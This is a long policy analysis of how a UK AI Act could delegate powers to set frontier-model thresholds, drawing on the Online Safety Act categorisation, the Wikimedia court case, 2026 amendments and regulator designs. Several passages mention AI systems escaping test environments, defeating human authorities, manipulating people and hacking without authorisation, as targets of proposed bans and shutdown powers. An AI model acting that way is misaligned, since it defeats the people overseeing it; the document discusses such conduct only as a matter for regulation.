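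The Constitution Committee shares the delegated powers committee's view that policy belongs in the bill and only details belong in instruments. It says ministers should seek a power only when they can clearly anticipate and define how they will use it. It also holds that regulations should not be used for taxes, new kinds of sanction or, as a general rule, new criminal offences. An AI Act that met these standards would have to state the penalty for releasing an untested model, even if regulations defined the test.

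The committee is particularly critical of governments that take powers because they have not yet decided what to do, which it calls "constitutionally objectionable". It does not distinguish between choices a government could make now and questions that researchers can't yet answer, but for frontier AI the standard needs that distinction. A government could decide before introducing its AI bill whether the Act should cover models that anyone can download, and the committee would be right to complain if it didn't. But the government can't know in advance which score in a virology test marks the point of danger, because researchers don't know either. A power to set that score later seems defensible, provided that the Act says what the score is for. The government could also follow another of the committee's suggestions and publish illustrative regulations alongside the bill, so that members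 could see at least one threshold before delegating the power to set it.

A Henry VIII power lets a minister amend an Act by regulations. Some of these powers are harmless, such as the one in the cyber bill that would let the minister raise the Act's maximum fines to reflect inflation. Clause 37(7) is more troubling because it would let the minister amend the procedure for issuing a code of practice, which tells firms how they can comply with the regulations. That procedure includes the duty to consult and Parliament's scrutiny of the code, so the minister could loosen the controls on himself. In September, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tabled an amendment to delete clause 37(7). The House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* describes the amendment as a response to a recommendation by the delegated powers committee.

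Whether a power over thresholds counts as a Henry VIII power can depend on where the drafter puts the first figure. The power in the illustrative clause does not count, because the threshold is in regulations from the start. It would count if the Act itself said "10^25 FLOP" and let the minister substitute another figure. The minister could do exactly the same thing under either version, so a power's limits matter more than its name. The second version is arguably better for Parliament, since members could debate and amend the first figure. The cyber bill achieves something similar. Parliament votes on the megawatt figures, but the bill inserts them into the 2018 regulations, which ministers can later amend without changing an Act.

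The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, universities and civil society, argued for keeping technical detail largely out of primary law, such as thresholds, requirements, access to models, evaluation metrics and reporting formats. It argued that AI capabilities and safety practices change too fast for an Act, and that some basic problems, including how to evaluate a model effectively, are unsolved. It proposed that Parliament delegate these matters to departments, regulators or expert bodies with enough resources, and introduce the regime step by step. The bill would carefully define terms such as "frontier AI" and "public safety" and apply at first only to well-resourced developers.

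Most of that list is clearly detail, but "requirements" is not. The paper left open what binding duties developers should have, if any, and a bill that left this to ministers would do exactly what the Constitution Committee objects to. In 2024 the paper also judged the cyber, biological and national security risks of the models of the time to be limited, and concluded that they did not justify restrictive regulation. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 makes that assessment much harder to defend for cyber security. The paper's argument about thresholds still holds, because it rests on the speed of change.

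### The British measures of 2026

During 2026 the government twice sought powers that touch on AI models by amending bills on other subjects, and a backbencher introduced his own bill. The first government measure followed a scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which people had used to create sexualised images, mainly of women and children, without consent. Ofcom admitted that it lacked the power to deal with the problem, because the Online Safety Act 2023 applies only partly to chatbots. In March the government proposed amendments to two bills. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) reports that the amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill would let ministers rewrite any part of the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content. The other, to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, concerned children's access to the internet.

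Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, told peers that the government had deliberately drawn the AI power broadly, saying there is "no stable technological line that separates one category of chatbot from another". He promised consultation, followed by regulations that both Houses would have to approve. Baroness Kidron objected that the power was limitless as worded and guaranteed no one protection. She thought it inappropriate that one person in one department could undo what Parliament had settled over years of debate. De Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote terrorism* that peers approved the power by 83 votes to 64.

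Lord Hanson's point about technology is a good reason to delegate the definition of a chatbot, but it doesn't explain why a minister needs power over the whole Online Safety Act. Subsections (3) and (6) of the illustrative clause have no counterpart here. Ministers may change anything in the Act, and the only stated limit is that the change must concern illegal AI-generated content. Lorna Woods, a law professor at Essex University who advises the Online Safety Act Network, told Yan that the amendments amounted to about another third of the Act. She also thought the power was too narrow and expected "a partial solution". Because the Crime and Policing Bill is about crime, new rules for chatbots would have to relate to illegal activity, although people also worry about addiction and mental health.

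Some of the criticism goes too far. The affirmative procedure lets members debate new rules but not amend them, so Yan is wrong to write that Parliament could only say yes or no without discussing their merits. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist at Middlesex University, pointed out that the powers are tied to specific harms and so are not quite unlimited. Elena Abrusci of Brunel University added that the Act already let ministers add offences to its scope by secondary legislation. A more practical worry is that technology companies may find the resulting rules easier to challenge in court and could concentrate their lobbying on a few ministers instead of hundreds of MPs.

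In the same debate the Lords voted 203 to 148 for Baroness Kidron's own amendment, which would put the rule in the Act itself. It would make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or offers advice on it, or one whose supplier has not assessed and reduced that risk. Lord Hanson replied that this would criminalise people who had no intent or knowledge, and that it would reach only companies based in the UK. Members could debate these faults because they had the text in front of them, which was not possible for regulations that did not yet exist. The Lords' votes did not settle either amendment, and in April Yan still described the ministerial power as a proposal.

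The cyber bill began without any provision aimed at AI models. In the Commons, Alex Sobel proposed a new clause, which ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, published as *Alex Sobel's amendment*. It would have let regulations give the minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, in an emergency. By late August several peers had tabled amendments on AI. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones tabled one to test whether the bill's "relevant digital services" included generative AI models. The House of Lords list also includes one from Lord Tarassenko, who wanted digital service providers to follow AISI guidance when they relied on an AI product.

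Lord Clement-Jones also proposed shutdown powers. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he called them a "vital safety net". The government refused, and the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", as Mondaq reported. It argued that blocking access in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing a system. On 12 October, however, the government announced that it would explore strengthening the bill against AI-related risks to essential services, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). The government tabled its own clause a week later.

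According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, that clause would help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent them from recurring. In an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. The two accounts differ in tone but are compatible, since an investigator trying to understand an incident would need to inspect companies and test their systems. The October clause is about examining AI systems, whereas the power that peers had asked for, and the government rejected in September, was to switch them off.

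In Smith's account, the developer of a model used by an energy company or a data centre could come within the bill as a "critical supplier". DSIT explains that a regulator designates such suppliers individually. The supplier must rely on network and information systems to provide goods or services to an essential or digital service. An incident affecting the supplier must also be capable of disrupting such services, and the disruption must be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or society. The clause sets no technical threshold for developers, which avoids most of the problems with FLOP and test scores. The developer of a small model embedded in the electricity grid could qualify, while the developer of a far more capable model that no essential service used would not. So the bill is suited to the risk that a model fails or misbehaves inside a hospital's systems, but it does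 little about the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon.

Parliament had very little time to consider any of this. The government tabled the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments in the Lords, long after MPs had finished their detailed work on the bill. Smith, writing on Saturday 24 October, thought the following Monday would probably be the only real chance for either House to scrutinise it. The bill had already grown a good deal. Mondaq counted 64 government amendments, including a scheme for high-risk suppliers. The Constitution Committee considers it unacceptable to introduce many significant clauses late. The government could reply that the July attack was recent and that Parliament would get another look when secondary legislation and a consultation with industry follow, but by then it would be too late for members to narrow the scope of the power.

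Smith also objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and may lose prompt access to them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Losing prompt access would be a real drawback, but it doesn't help decide who should hold the power, since developers could equally delay a release because of a duty in an Act.

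Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill leaves the minister much less to decide, because it sets out the ban itself and defines the banned systems by their power to defeat the human authorities. It also provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors", which Mondaq describes as resources or inputs that developers could use to build such a system. ControlAI drafted the bill and published a version called the *UK ASI Security Bill*, which may differ in detail from the one introduced. That version has a separate clause on "precursor skills". A skill qualifies if growing proficiency in it is "reasonably regarded" as a sign that a system is approaching superintelligence and the minister has described it in regulations. The regulations must include cyber attack, manipulation of people, acquisition of money and the development of high-risk technology.

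The delegation is fairly disciplined. The Act names the dangers and obliges the minister to act, and a court could review an addition to the list because the first condition refers to what is reasonable, not what the minister thinks. The difficulty is measurement, because the draft defines the cyber skill as a capability to gain unauthorised access to computer systems independently, without saying how well or how often a system must do so. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had already done this by the summer of 2026. If any success counts, the definition covers systems already in use and does little to identify the dangerous ones. Requiring a high degree of skill would mean setting a threshold in the regulations, and nobody knows what level of hacking ability indicates that superintelligence is near. The bill is unlikely to pass in any case, because private members' bills seldom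 become law without government support, and in September the government refused even emergency shutdown powers.

### Stating principles first and making rules later

These drafting problems all arise because someone has to write a detailed rule before the necessary knowledge exists. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest that lawmakers begin with less detail. A principle would require frontier AI systems to be safe and secure, while a rule would require developers to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and give firms more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt to new circumstances and suit a regulator that does not yet know which behaviour would best serve its objective. Requirements can also fall anywhere between the two, and the right level of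 detail may differ for security controls, evaluations and the other practices the paper considers.

They recommend that policymakers first require developers to follow high-level principles, and some rules where these are already possible. Regulators and third parties would watch closely how each developer complied, while the government urgently built up its own expertise. Over time the regime would probably acquire more rules. An Act following this approach could impose a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from substantially helping anyone make a biological weapon. In the first year, the regulator would read each developer's safety plan and object to the weak ones. Once researchers had agreed on a good test, the minister could use an enabling clause to make it compulsory.

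Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions on which the recommendation depends. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that many safety practices are still at an early stage. They also assume that developers are best placed to improve these practices and can cope with regulatory uncertainty, but that their incentives do not match the public interest. Regulators, in their view, have limited expertise and information but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They say that anyone who rejects some of these assumptions may prefer more rules from the start.

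The assumption about regulators is the most doubtful. A regulator that cannot write a good test may also struggle to find the flaws in a developer's test, particularly when the developer knows far more about the model. If the regulator has few or inexperienced staff, "reasonable steps" will tend to mean whatever developers were already doing. The Tony Blair Institute's paper also favours principles, and would build on the promises that 16 companies made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, including one to define thresholds for intolerable risk. If Parliament enacted that promise as it stands, the law would require every company to have a threshold but let each choose its own, which is very close to what the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee complained about.

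Firms usually object that principles create uncertainty, since a developer may learn that its precautions were inadequate only when the regulator stops a release or a court imposes a fine. Schuett and colleagues accept this uncertainty because they have in mind large firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which can afford lawyers and can ask the regulator what it expects. A smaller developer that came within the law after a minister lowered the threshold would be in a worse position, so the case for principles weakens as the law covers smaller firms. Guidance would help such firms, but if it gradually became binding in practice, officials would be making law that Parliament never saw.

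While the law consists mainly of principles, the regulator makes the important decisions one company at a time and no instrument comes before either House, which Lord Hanson's critics might not expect. Members get a vote only when someone turns the regulator's accumulated practice into regulations. Principles also cannot settle who the Act covers. A duty to be "safe and secure" that applied to every developer would cover the makers of spam filters, so even an Act made of principles needs a coverage threshold from its first day and a clause that says who may change it.

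## Whether a minister, a regulator or a board writes the standard

The illustrative clause gave the power over thresholds to the Secretary of State, but an Act could give it to someone else. The choice affects how much the person setting a threshold knows about AI, and whether MPs can hold anyone responsible for it. British law offers four main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the figure | Who answers to Parliament | British example |
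|---|---|---|---|
| Minister alone | The minister, with civil servants' help | The minister | Main power in the cyber bill |
| Minister with compulsory expert advice | The minister, after a named body has reported | The minister | User thresholds under the Online Safety Act |
| Rule-making regulator | The regulator's board | The board, when select committees question it | Financial Conduct Authority |
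| Private standards body | A technical committee | The minister who adopts the text | Toy safety standards |

When a minister sets the standard alone, no outside body has to put its own view on record, although civil servants brief him and most Acts make him consult somebody. Members voting on his threshold may therefore never learn that the experts wanted a different one. The advantage is that responsibility is clear. If the threshold exempts a model that later helps someone attack a hospital, the Commons knows whom to question. The weakness is that few departments have staff who can tell a good virology test from a bad one.

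An Act can make up for this by requiring an expert body to research the question and advise the minister before he makes regulations. If the body must also publish its advice, members can compare it with the draft regulations. The minister may still reject the advice, and he is responsible for the result either way.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms, makes binding rules under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. It publishes a draft with a cost-benefit analysis and invites comments, and then its board makes the rule without a vote in Parliament. The Treasury appoints the chair and chief executive, select committees question them, and a 2023 Act requires the FCA to notify the Commons Treasury Committee when it consults on rules. The FCA can also waive or modify a rule for a single firm, a power that would be useful to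 an AI regulator when a harmless model exceeds a compute threshold.

Parliament keeps some control over what the FCA regulates. The Treasury, not the FCA, decides by order which financial activities need the FCA's permission, and Parliament must approve any order that adds a new activity. An AI Act could copy this division. A minister would set the coverage threshold with Parliament's approval, and a regulator would write and revise the tests for covered models. Members would then vote on who is regulated but not on how hard the tests are, so a regulator could make coverage almost meaningless by setting easy tests.

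Private bodies write many of the standards for ordinary products. The British Standards Institution, for example, publishes toy safety standards drafted by committees of manufacturers, laboratories and consumer groups. Once a minister has designated a standard, the law presumes that a toy which meets it also meets the corresponding legal requirements. A law that names one edition of a standard becomes outdated when that edition does. If the law instead adopts the standard "as amended from time to time", a private committee can change the law without a vote, which is the sub-delegation the Constitution Committee dislikes. Designating each edition separately avoids both problems but adds a step to an already slow process, since committees work by consensus and often need about three years. People have also long complained about having to buy the text. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled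 in favour of two organisations that wanted free access to European toy standards.

The main difficulty with having a private body write the standard for frontier AI would be finding independent committee members, because many of the people who could design a good test work for the developers that would have to pass it.

### How Ofcom and the ministers chose a number

Schedule 11 to the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* required Ofcom to do research and give advice before a minister could set certain thresholds. This is a useful precedent for AI because the whole process is on record, from the research to a court case and its aftermath.

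The Act places basic duties on services where users can see one another's posts, and heavier duties on "Category 1" services. The heavier duties include letting adults filter out users who have not verified their identity, protecting journalism and publishing transparency reports. The Act required the minister to define Category 1 by services' number of users, their features and any other characteristics he thought relevant, taking into account how easily, quickly and widely posts spread.

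Ofcom's *Categorisation* (2024) describes the research, which ran from June 2023 to January 2024. Ofcom analysed data on how many people visited each service, catalogued the services' features and invited evidence from anyone interested. It concluded that the two features that did most to spread posts were content recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, and tools for forwarding posts. It advised the minister to cover services with a recommender system and over 34 million British users, or with both features and over 7 million.

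These figures are about half and a tenth of the population. The research supported the idea that posts spread further on larger services, but not that anything changes at 7 million users. Ofcom acknowledged that it had used its "regulatory judgement". It also estimated that its thresholds would probably cover 12 to 16 services, and thought that number was about right. An AI regulator would probably work similarly, listing the models that most experts want covered and looking for a FLOP figure that separates them from the rest. This method is reasonable, but choosing a threshold this way is partly a decision about how many companies to regulate.

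Ministers were unhappy with the advice. In *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science Innovation and Technology*, the High Court judgment on a later challenge, Johnson (2025) counted 14 formal submissions from officials between March 2024 and February 2025. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State who first received the advice, worried that the thresholds would probably cover Amazon but not Pornhub, and that they missed small but risky services. Officials explained that other parts of the Act dealt with pornography and that Category 1 was meant for services with a large influence on public debate. In *Letter from DSIT Secretary of State to Ofcom*, Donelan (2024) asked for more information. Dawes (2024), Ofcom's chief executive, replied in April, explaining how Ofcom had developed and tested the user numbers.

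That month a group of mid-sized services complained more specifically that Ofcom's definition of a recommender system was so broad that it would cover almost any site that organised its content. The group included the Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that hosts Wikipedia. Officials considered several ways to exclude Wikipedia, such as exempting charities or services without paid advertising, but feared that new wording would create loopholes unless Ofcom did more research. Ofcom believed that it had no statutory power to do that research until the first regulations were in force.

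A new government took office in July 2024 and ended up in the same position. Baroness Jones, a minister in the department, agreed to the proposals "reluctantly" because "our hands are largely tied by the constraints of the Act". Legally, this was not quite true, because the Act required ministers to take the advice into account but allowed them to depart from it. But they had no other research to rely on, and their officials had warned them against changing the wording. The Secretary of State, Peter Kyle, accepted Ofcom's thresholds in September.

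The UK Government's *Online Safety Act 2023 (Category 1, Category 2A and Category 2B Threshold Conditions) Regulations* (2025) contain the figures Ofcom had recommended, including those for two lighter categories.

| Category | Average monthly UK users | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 34 million | Recommender system |
| 1 (alternative) | More than 7 million | Recommender system and a way to forward or share posts |
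| 2A | More than 7 million | Search engine not limited to a specific topic |
| 2B | More than 3 million | Private direct messages |

In Parliament, critics were mostly concerned about small, dangerous services such as suicide forums. While the Act was still a bill, an amendment associated with Baroness Morgan had made it possible to put a service in Category 1 for its features alone, however few users it had. *Background briefing*, written for the Lords debate, complained that Ofcom had disregarded this flexibility. Ofcom had considered the option but rejected it because it thought the number of users mattered too. Kyle acknowledged, in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 16th December 2024* (2024), that critics thought the risk of harm more important than size, but he replied that "this is the position under the Act".

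A Commons committee approved the regulations by 10 votes to 3. In the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones asked peers to regret that the regulations placed no Category 1 duties on small, high-risk platforms. Expressing regret would not have stopped the regulations, and both Houses approved them. Kyle made them on 26 February 2025.

The process made it hard to tell who was responsible for leaving out the small forums. Ofcom had only advised, ministers blamed the Act, and members could not amend the draft. An AI Act could reduce the problem by letting its expert adviser demand information from developers and continue its research before the first threshold is set. A minister who disliked the advice could then ask for alternatives and choose between them.

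### Wikipedia in the High Court

The Wikimedia Foundation and an anonymous volunteer editor asked the High Court to quash the Category 1 thresholds. About 26 million people in Britain use Wikipedia each month, far above the 7 million threshold. Most of them look up an article and read it, so little on the site could be called viral. But volunteer moderators have a tool, the New Pages Feed, that uses algorithms to sort new articles for checking. The regulations defined a recommender system as one that uses algorithms to affect how users may encounter other people's content, which, read literally, could include the feed.

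If the rules had covered Wikipedia, readers who filtered out unverified users might have been left with pages that made no sense, because many editors, often anonymous, write its articles. The Wikimedia Foundation said it might have to turn away about three-quarters of its British readers to stay below 7 million users.

It first argued that Kyle had failed to consider how the two features affected the spread of posts, as the Act required, because he had not looked at services where they played only a minor part. Mr Justice Johnson held that the duty was general. The minister had to consider the likely effect of such features across a vast number of services, and it was neither necessary nor possible to work through every way each might operate.

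The second argument was that the thresholds were irrational. The judge accepted that they were imperfect and might cover services with no real risk of viral spread. But Ofcom and the minister had known this, and even by the hearing nobody had suggested a better worked-out alternative. He quoted an earlier judgment that a policymaker may prefer a broad measure to a finely tuned one, even if it covers some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones. He also said that the court could still review the regulations despite the regulator's advice and the approval of both Houses, but that both made him more cautious about finding a basic flaw in the reasoning.

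The foundation also relied on human rights, including freedom of expression, but the judge refused permission to proceed on that ground because neither side had asked him to decide whether Wikipedia was in Category 1. He dismissed the case in August 2025 but stressed that this was no "green light" for rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia. If Ofcom placed Wikipedia in Category 1 and it could not continue to operate, the minister might have to amend the regulations or create an exemption.

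A developer challenging an AI threshold would probably face the same difficulty. Even defenders of compute thresholds concede that they are crude, but a court following this reasoning would want the developer to show a better alternative. It would be more likely to intervene if the minister had ignored the expert advice without explanation, or if a rule seriously interfered with a protected right.

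The judge also noted that Parliament could have let the regulator decide case by case which services belonged in Category 1, since there would probably be fewer than 20. Parliament chose general criteria instead. The same choice exists for frontier AI, where only a handful of companies matter. Naming each covered model would avoid accidents like the New Pages Feed, but developers would find it harder to plan and Parliament would have no threshold to vote on.

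In July 2026 Ofcom told the foundation that Wikipedia was not currently a Category 1 service. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, attributed this to "a novel reading of the law". According to Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation*, Wikipedia remains on a watch list of services that could enter Category 1, along with Apple's iMessage and Meta's Threads. The register Ofcom published that month lists eleven Category 1 services, including Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X. Baroness Jones had feared that the category would include Google Maps, Google Photos, Amazon and eBay, but it includes none of them.

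So the result was close to what ministers had wanted, but neither they nor Parliament had corrected the text. More than a year after the vote, Ofcom reached that result by interpreting a definition it had itself proposed. The user numbers caused less trouble than the terms around them, especially "content recommender system" and "user". An AI threshold of 10^25 FLOP could lead to similar disputes, mostly about which operations count as training and when a modified model becomes a new one. Members who vote on such a threshold should probably spend more time on the definitions than on the figure.

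The litigation continues. Mondaq's *Challenging Ofcom Under The Online Safety Act* reports that several services have appealed to the Upper Tribunal against their designation.

The strongest reason not to copy this process unchanged is that it is slow. Ofcom had hoped to publish its register by the end of 2024. The codes of practice that bring many of the Category 1 duties into effect were not due before 2027, more than three years after the Act was passed. An election and a lawsuit explain some of the delay. But if the largest AI training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will grow 125-fold in three years, and the first threshold will be out of date before anyone has to comply with it.

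### Three proposals for an AI regulator

Neither parliamentary committee that called for an AI law in 2026 would leave everything to a minister, but they divide the work differently. Under the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's scheme, ministers decide what risks are acceptable, AISI supplies evidence and a separate regulator enforces the requirements. This is fairly close to the Online Safety Act. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee lists ten critical weaknesses in current safeguards, including missing definitions of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee wants developers of "designated high-risk systems" to back up their safety claims with evidence, and wants a system reassessed whenever its capabilities, safeguards or use change materially. The regulator could require independent verification of those claims and suspend services.

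This division sensibly leaves value judgements to ministers, who should defend a decision to tolerate some risk. It is less clear about who chooses the test and the cut-off score, and that choice can undo the minister's decision. If AISI chooses, a body with no statutory accountability sets the effective limit. If the regulator chooses, it needs its own experts. The safest course is probably for AISI to recommend a test and publish its reasons, and for the minister to adopt the test in regulations.

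The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for a single, independent statutory body. Legislation would classify AI systems by risk, ban some uses and require prior approval for others. The body would monitor harms, set codes of practice and transparency requirements, and punish wrongdoing. Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, said the body should also "set policy", which is further than the Commons committee would go. If policy includes how much risk is acceptable, an unelected board would make a decision that the Commons committee reserves for ministers.

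The human rights committee covers more than frontier models, including privacy and automated decisions about individuals. That breadth is a good reason to have one place to complain, but not necessarily to have one body write every standard. Measuring how well a model can hack has little in common with deciding whether an employer used a fair recruitment program. Sophie Sheldon, a partner at the law firm Simmons & Simmons, told ITPro that the report supported those who think Britain's patchwork of sector regulators is struggling to keep pace.

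ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* goes furthest in taking the power away from ministers. It proposes turning AISI into a licensing authority. The authority's AI Security Board, advised by a Scientific Advisory Group, would define the thresholds and capabilities that require a licence, and could order a model to be shut down. The initial thresholds would be 10^25 FLOP for training a model and 10^17 FLOP per second for operating a data centre. Developers building applications on a licensed model would also need a licence, which they would get automatically unless they significantly increased the model's capabilities.

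The data centre threshold shows how much depends on the number a board chooses. About 320 A100 chips, running at their rated speed, are enough to reach the threshold of 10^17 FLOP per second. A centre of that size would need more than three years to perform the 10^25 operations that require a training licence. A threshold this low may be justified, for example because developers can spread one training run across several centres. But it would bring many ordinary data centres into a scheme meant for catastrophic risks, and under this proposal members of Parliament would not vote on whether the board should keep it.

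ControlAI would also ban certain capabilities in models below the thresholds, including "environmental breakout" (escaping from a test environment) and improving other AI systems. These bans would cover small but dangerous models that a compute threshold misses. They would also give the board very wide discretion, since ordinary software tools that help engineers train a model could arguably count as improving AI. ControlAI's draft bill on superintelligence is more cautious, because the minister would describe the dangerous skills in regulations.

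The government had apparently not published a formal reply to either committee by the end of November 2026. When the human rights committee reported in September, the Prime Minister's spokesman told reporters that AISI existed to ground policy decisions "in evidence rather than speculation", according to LBC's *The UK 'needs access' to US and Chinese AI models*. He did not say whether the government would create a regulator. The government has not responded directly to ControlAI's proposal for a board either, although ministers did reject the emergency shutdown powers that peers proposed in September.

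The fullest statement of the government's position is 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, on Andy Burnham's 30 November evidence to MPs. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's help to companies that want independent evaluation of their models. He wants other countries to agree to four "guardrails", one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. He did not announce a regulator to require such checks in Britain.

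### Independence and industry influence

Independence from ministers matters most when the evidence is unwelcome. A government courting investment from an AI company may not want to hear that the company's new model is dangerous. AISI is part of government, and ministers can change its remit without asking Parliament. They did so in February 2025, when they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and concentrated its work on security. In November 2026, AISI published a letter on the growing risks because the Prime Minister asked it to. Ofcom didn't need such a request, because the Online Safety Act required it to publish its advice. A short clause in an AI Act could require AISI to do the same.

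Independence from ministers can also make a body harder for Parliament to correct. If an FCA-style board sets a bad AI threshold, members can question the chair but cannot vote the rule down. They would have to persuade the Treasury or its equivalent to intervene, or pass an Act. This seems acceptable for the details of a test, where mistakes are common and the regulator needs to fix them quickly, but less so for the threshold that decides whether the law applies to a company.

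Industry can influence a minister, a regulator or a standards body, though by different means. Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI* summarises the 2024 recommendations of a Lords committee, which warned that developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that favoured them. The committee called for stronger governance and more transparency in both the science department and AISI to prevent regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Developers have an obvious reason to lobby over the choice of threshold. A developer that lets people download its model and run it themselves escapes a rule based on the number of users, but is the main target of a rule based on whether anyone can recall a released model.

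TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that the choice of test can also favour rich companies, which can more easily afford an expensive one. This is a reason for a regulator to publish which companies proposed a test and what it would cost a smaller competitor, but not a reason to reject a good test.

The Online Safety Act case suggests that published expert advice gives ministers some protection from lobbying. The mid-sized services wrote to the Secretary of State and were heard, but officials would not change the definition without evidence. The complaint about Wikipedia was a good one, though. The same protection makes it hard for companies to get a faulty rule corrected, unless the expert body itself has to answer their objections.

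AISI faces a different kind of pressure, because it tests models with the developers' permission. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reports that in 2024 a Commons committee doubted whether AISI could rely on getting access to unreleased models without the power to compel it. The committee also wanted AISI to disclose which models it had tested, what it had found and whether it had asked for changes. An institute that depends on developers' goodwill has reason to be careful about publishing results that embarrass them. A legal right of access would remove most of that dependence.

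### Staff and pay

Whoever writes the standard needs people who understand frontier models, and developers pay such people very well. Britain starts from a relatively strong position. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, puts the allocation for AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies about $80 million for AISI. But the Commons committee noted that AISI's work depends on its ability to attract talent.

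A regulator outside the civil service, such as the FCA, has more freedom over pay and can charge the firms it regulates. If ten frontier developers shared the cost of a body as large as AISI, each would pay about $8 million a year, less than 1% of the $1 billion research budget that would bring a company within Anthropic's proposed framework. Funding is therefore not a serious obstacle, at least if the law covers only large firms. But a regulator with so few payers could worry about losing one, and companies may contest the charges. Mondaq reports that Ofcom's fees under the Online Safety Act are already under judicial review.

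Even with higher pay, a specialist may move from a developer to the regulator and back within a few years, taking useful knowledge in both directions. Strict rules against such moves would protect the regulator's independence but shrink an already small pool of candidates. A more practical rule would require staff to declare their shares in AI companies and keep them out of decisions about a recent employer.

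### Whether the tester should also be the regulator

The case for making AISI the regulator is that it already has the expertise. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour supporter's argument for an AI bill, calls AISI well positioned for that reason. ControlAI adds that the government had already promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. A merged body could issue an order the same day it got a worrying test result, without first persuading another organisation. It would also save the expense of recruiting two sets of specialists from the same small pool.

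However, a body that both tests and licenses models has to defend its earlier decisions. If it approves a model and an outside researcher then finds a serious flaw in the test, admitting the flaw means admitting that the approval was a mistake. AISI has been careful to avoid this position. Gilbert + Tobin quote its statement that it would not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. Developers may also tell a research institute about a problem that they would hide from a body that can fine them. This argument is weaker if the law requires disclosure, but a company can meet a legal demand for documents and still volunteer very little.

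Regulation also requires skills that have little to do with testing AI. Mondaq reports that Ofcom opened 40 formal investigations under the Online Safety Act in 18 months and imposed £7 million in penalties, most of which remained unpaid. An AI regulator would need investigators and litigators too. If AISI had to build such an organisation, its managers might have much less time for science.

Keeping AISI and the regulator separate is probably better than merging them, but only if the regulator has enough technical staff to question AISI's findings. Otherwise it will enforce whatever AISI recommends, and two bodies will provide no more of a check than one. The best argument for a merger is that AISI needs powers to see the models, but an Act could give AISI a right to test any covered model and publish the results, while leaving the power to stop a release with the regulator.

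## Approval and rejection of instruments at Westminster

A threshold set by regulations normally has to go before Parliament, whoever advises the minister. The enabling Act fixes the procedure in advance, so members cannot choose a stricter one when a particular threshold is controversial. Ministers make most regulations as statutory instruments, a form of law governed by the *Statutory Instruments Act 1946*. Parliament's part begins when the department "lays" the instrument, or formally presents it to each House.

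| Procedure | Status when laid | Period | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made negative | Signed into law, usually not yet in force | 40 days | A vote in either House to annul it |
| Draft negative (rare) | Draft | 40 days | A vote in either House against it |
| Draft affirmative | Draft | No time limit | Either House refuses to approve it |
| Made affirmative (urgent cases) | Signed into law, often already in force | Usually 28 or 40 days | Parliament does not approve it in time |
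| Super-affirmative | Proposal, followed by a final draft | Usually 60 days for comments, then a vote | Either House refuses to approve the final draft |

### The negative procedure

Around 75% of instruments follow the negative procedure, according to the Institute for Government. The minister usually signs the instrument and then lays it, by convention at least 21 days before it takes effect. Either House has 40 days to annul it. The 40-day count stops while Parliament is dissolved or between sessions, and while both Houses are adjourned for more than four days, according to *Time limits* in Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure. The 21 days are calendar days, so a minister could lay a new AI threshold at the start of the summer recess and have it in force before MPs returned, although they would still have most of their 40 days left.

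An MP who objects to an instrument tables a motion called a prayer, which asks the King to annul it. The government decides whether to find time for a debate. UK Parliament's *What happens to statutory instruments under the negative procedure* says the government need not give the whole House a vote, even if a committee debates the prayer. After the 40 days, an MP can still propose revoking the instrument. The same guide says a successful motion would prevent further action under the instrument, but *Living on a prayer (motion)*, an article on these debates, says nobody has tested the legal effect of such a motion.

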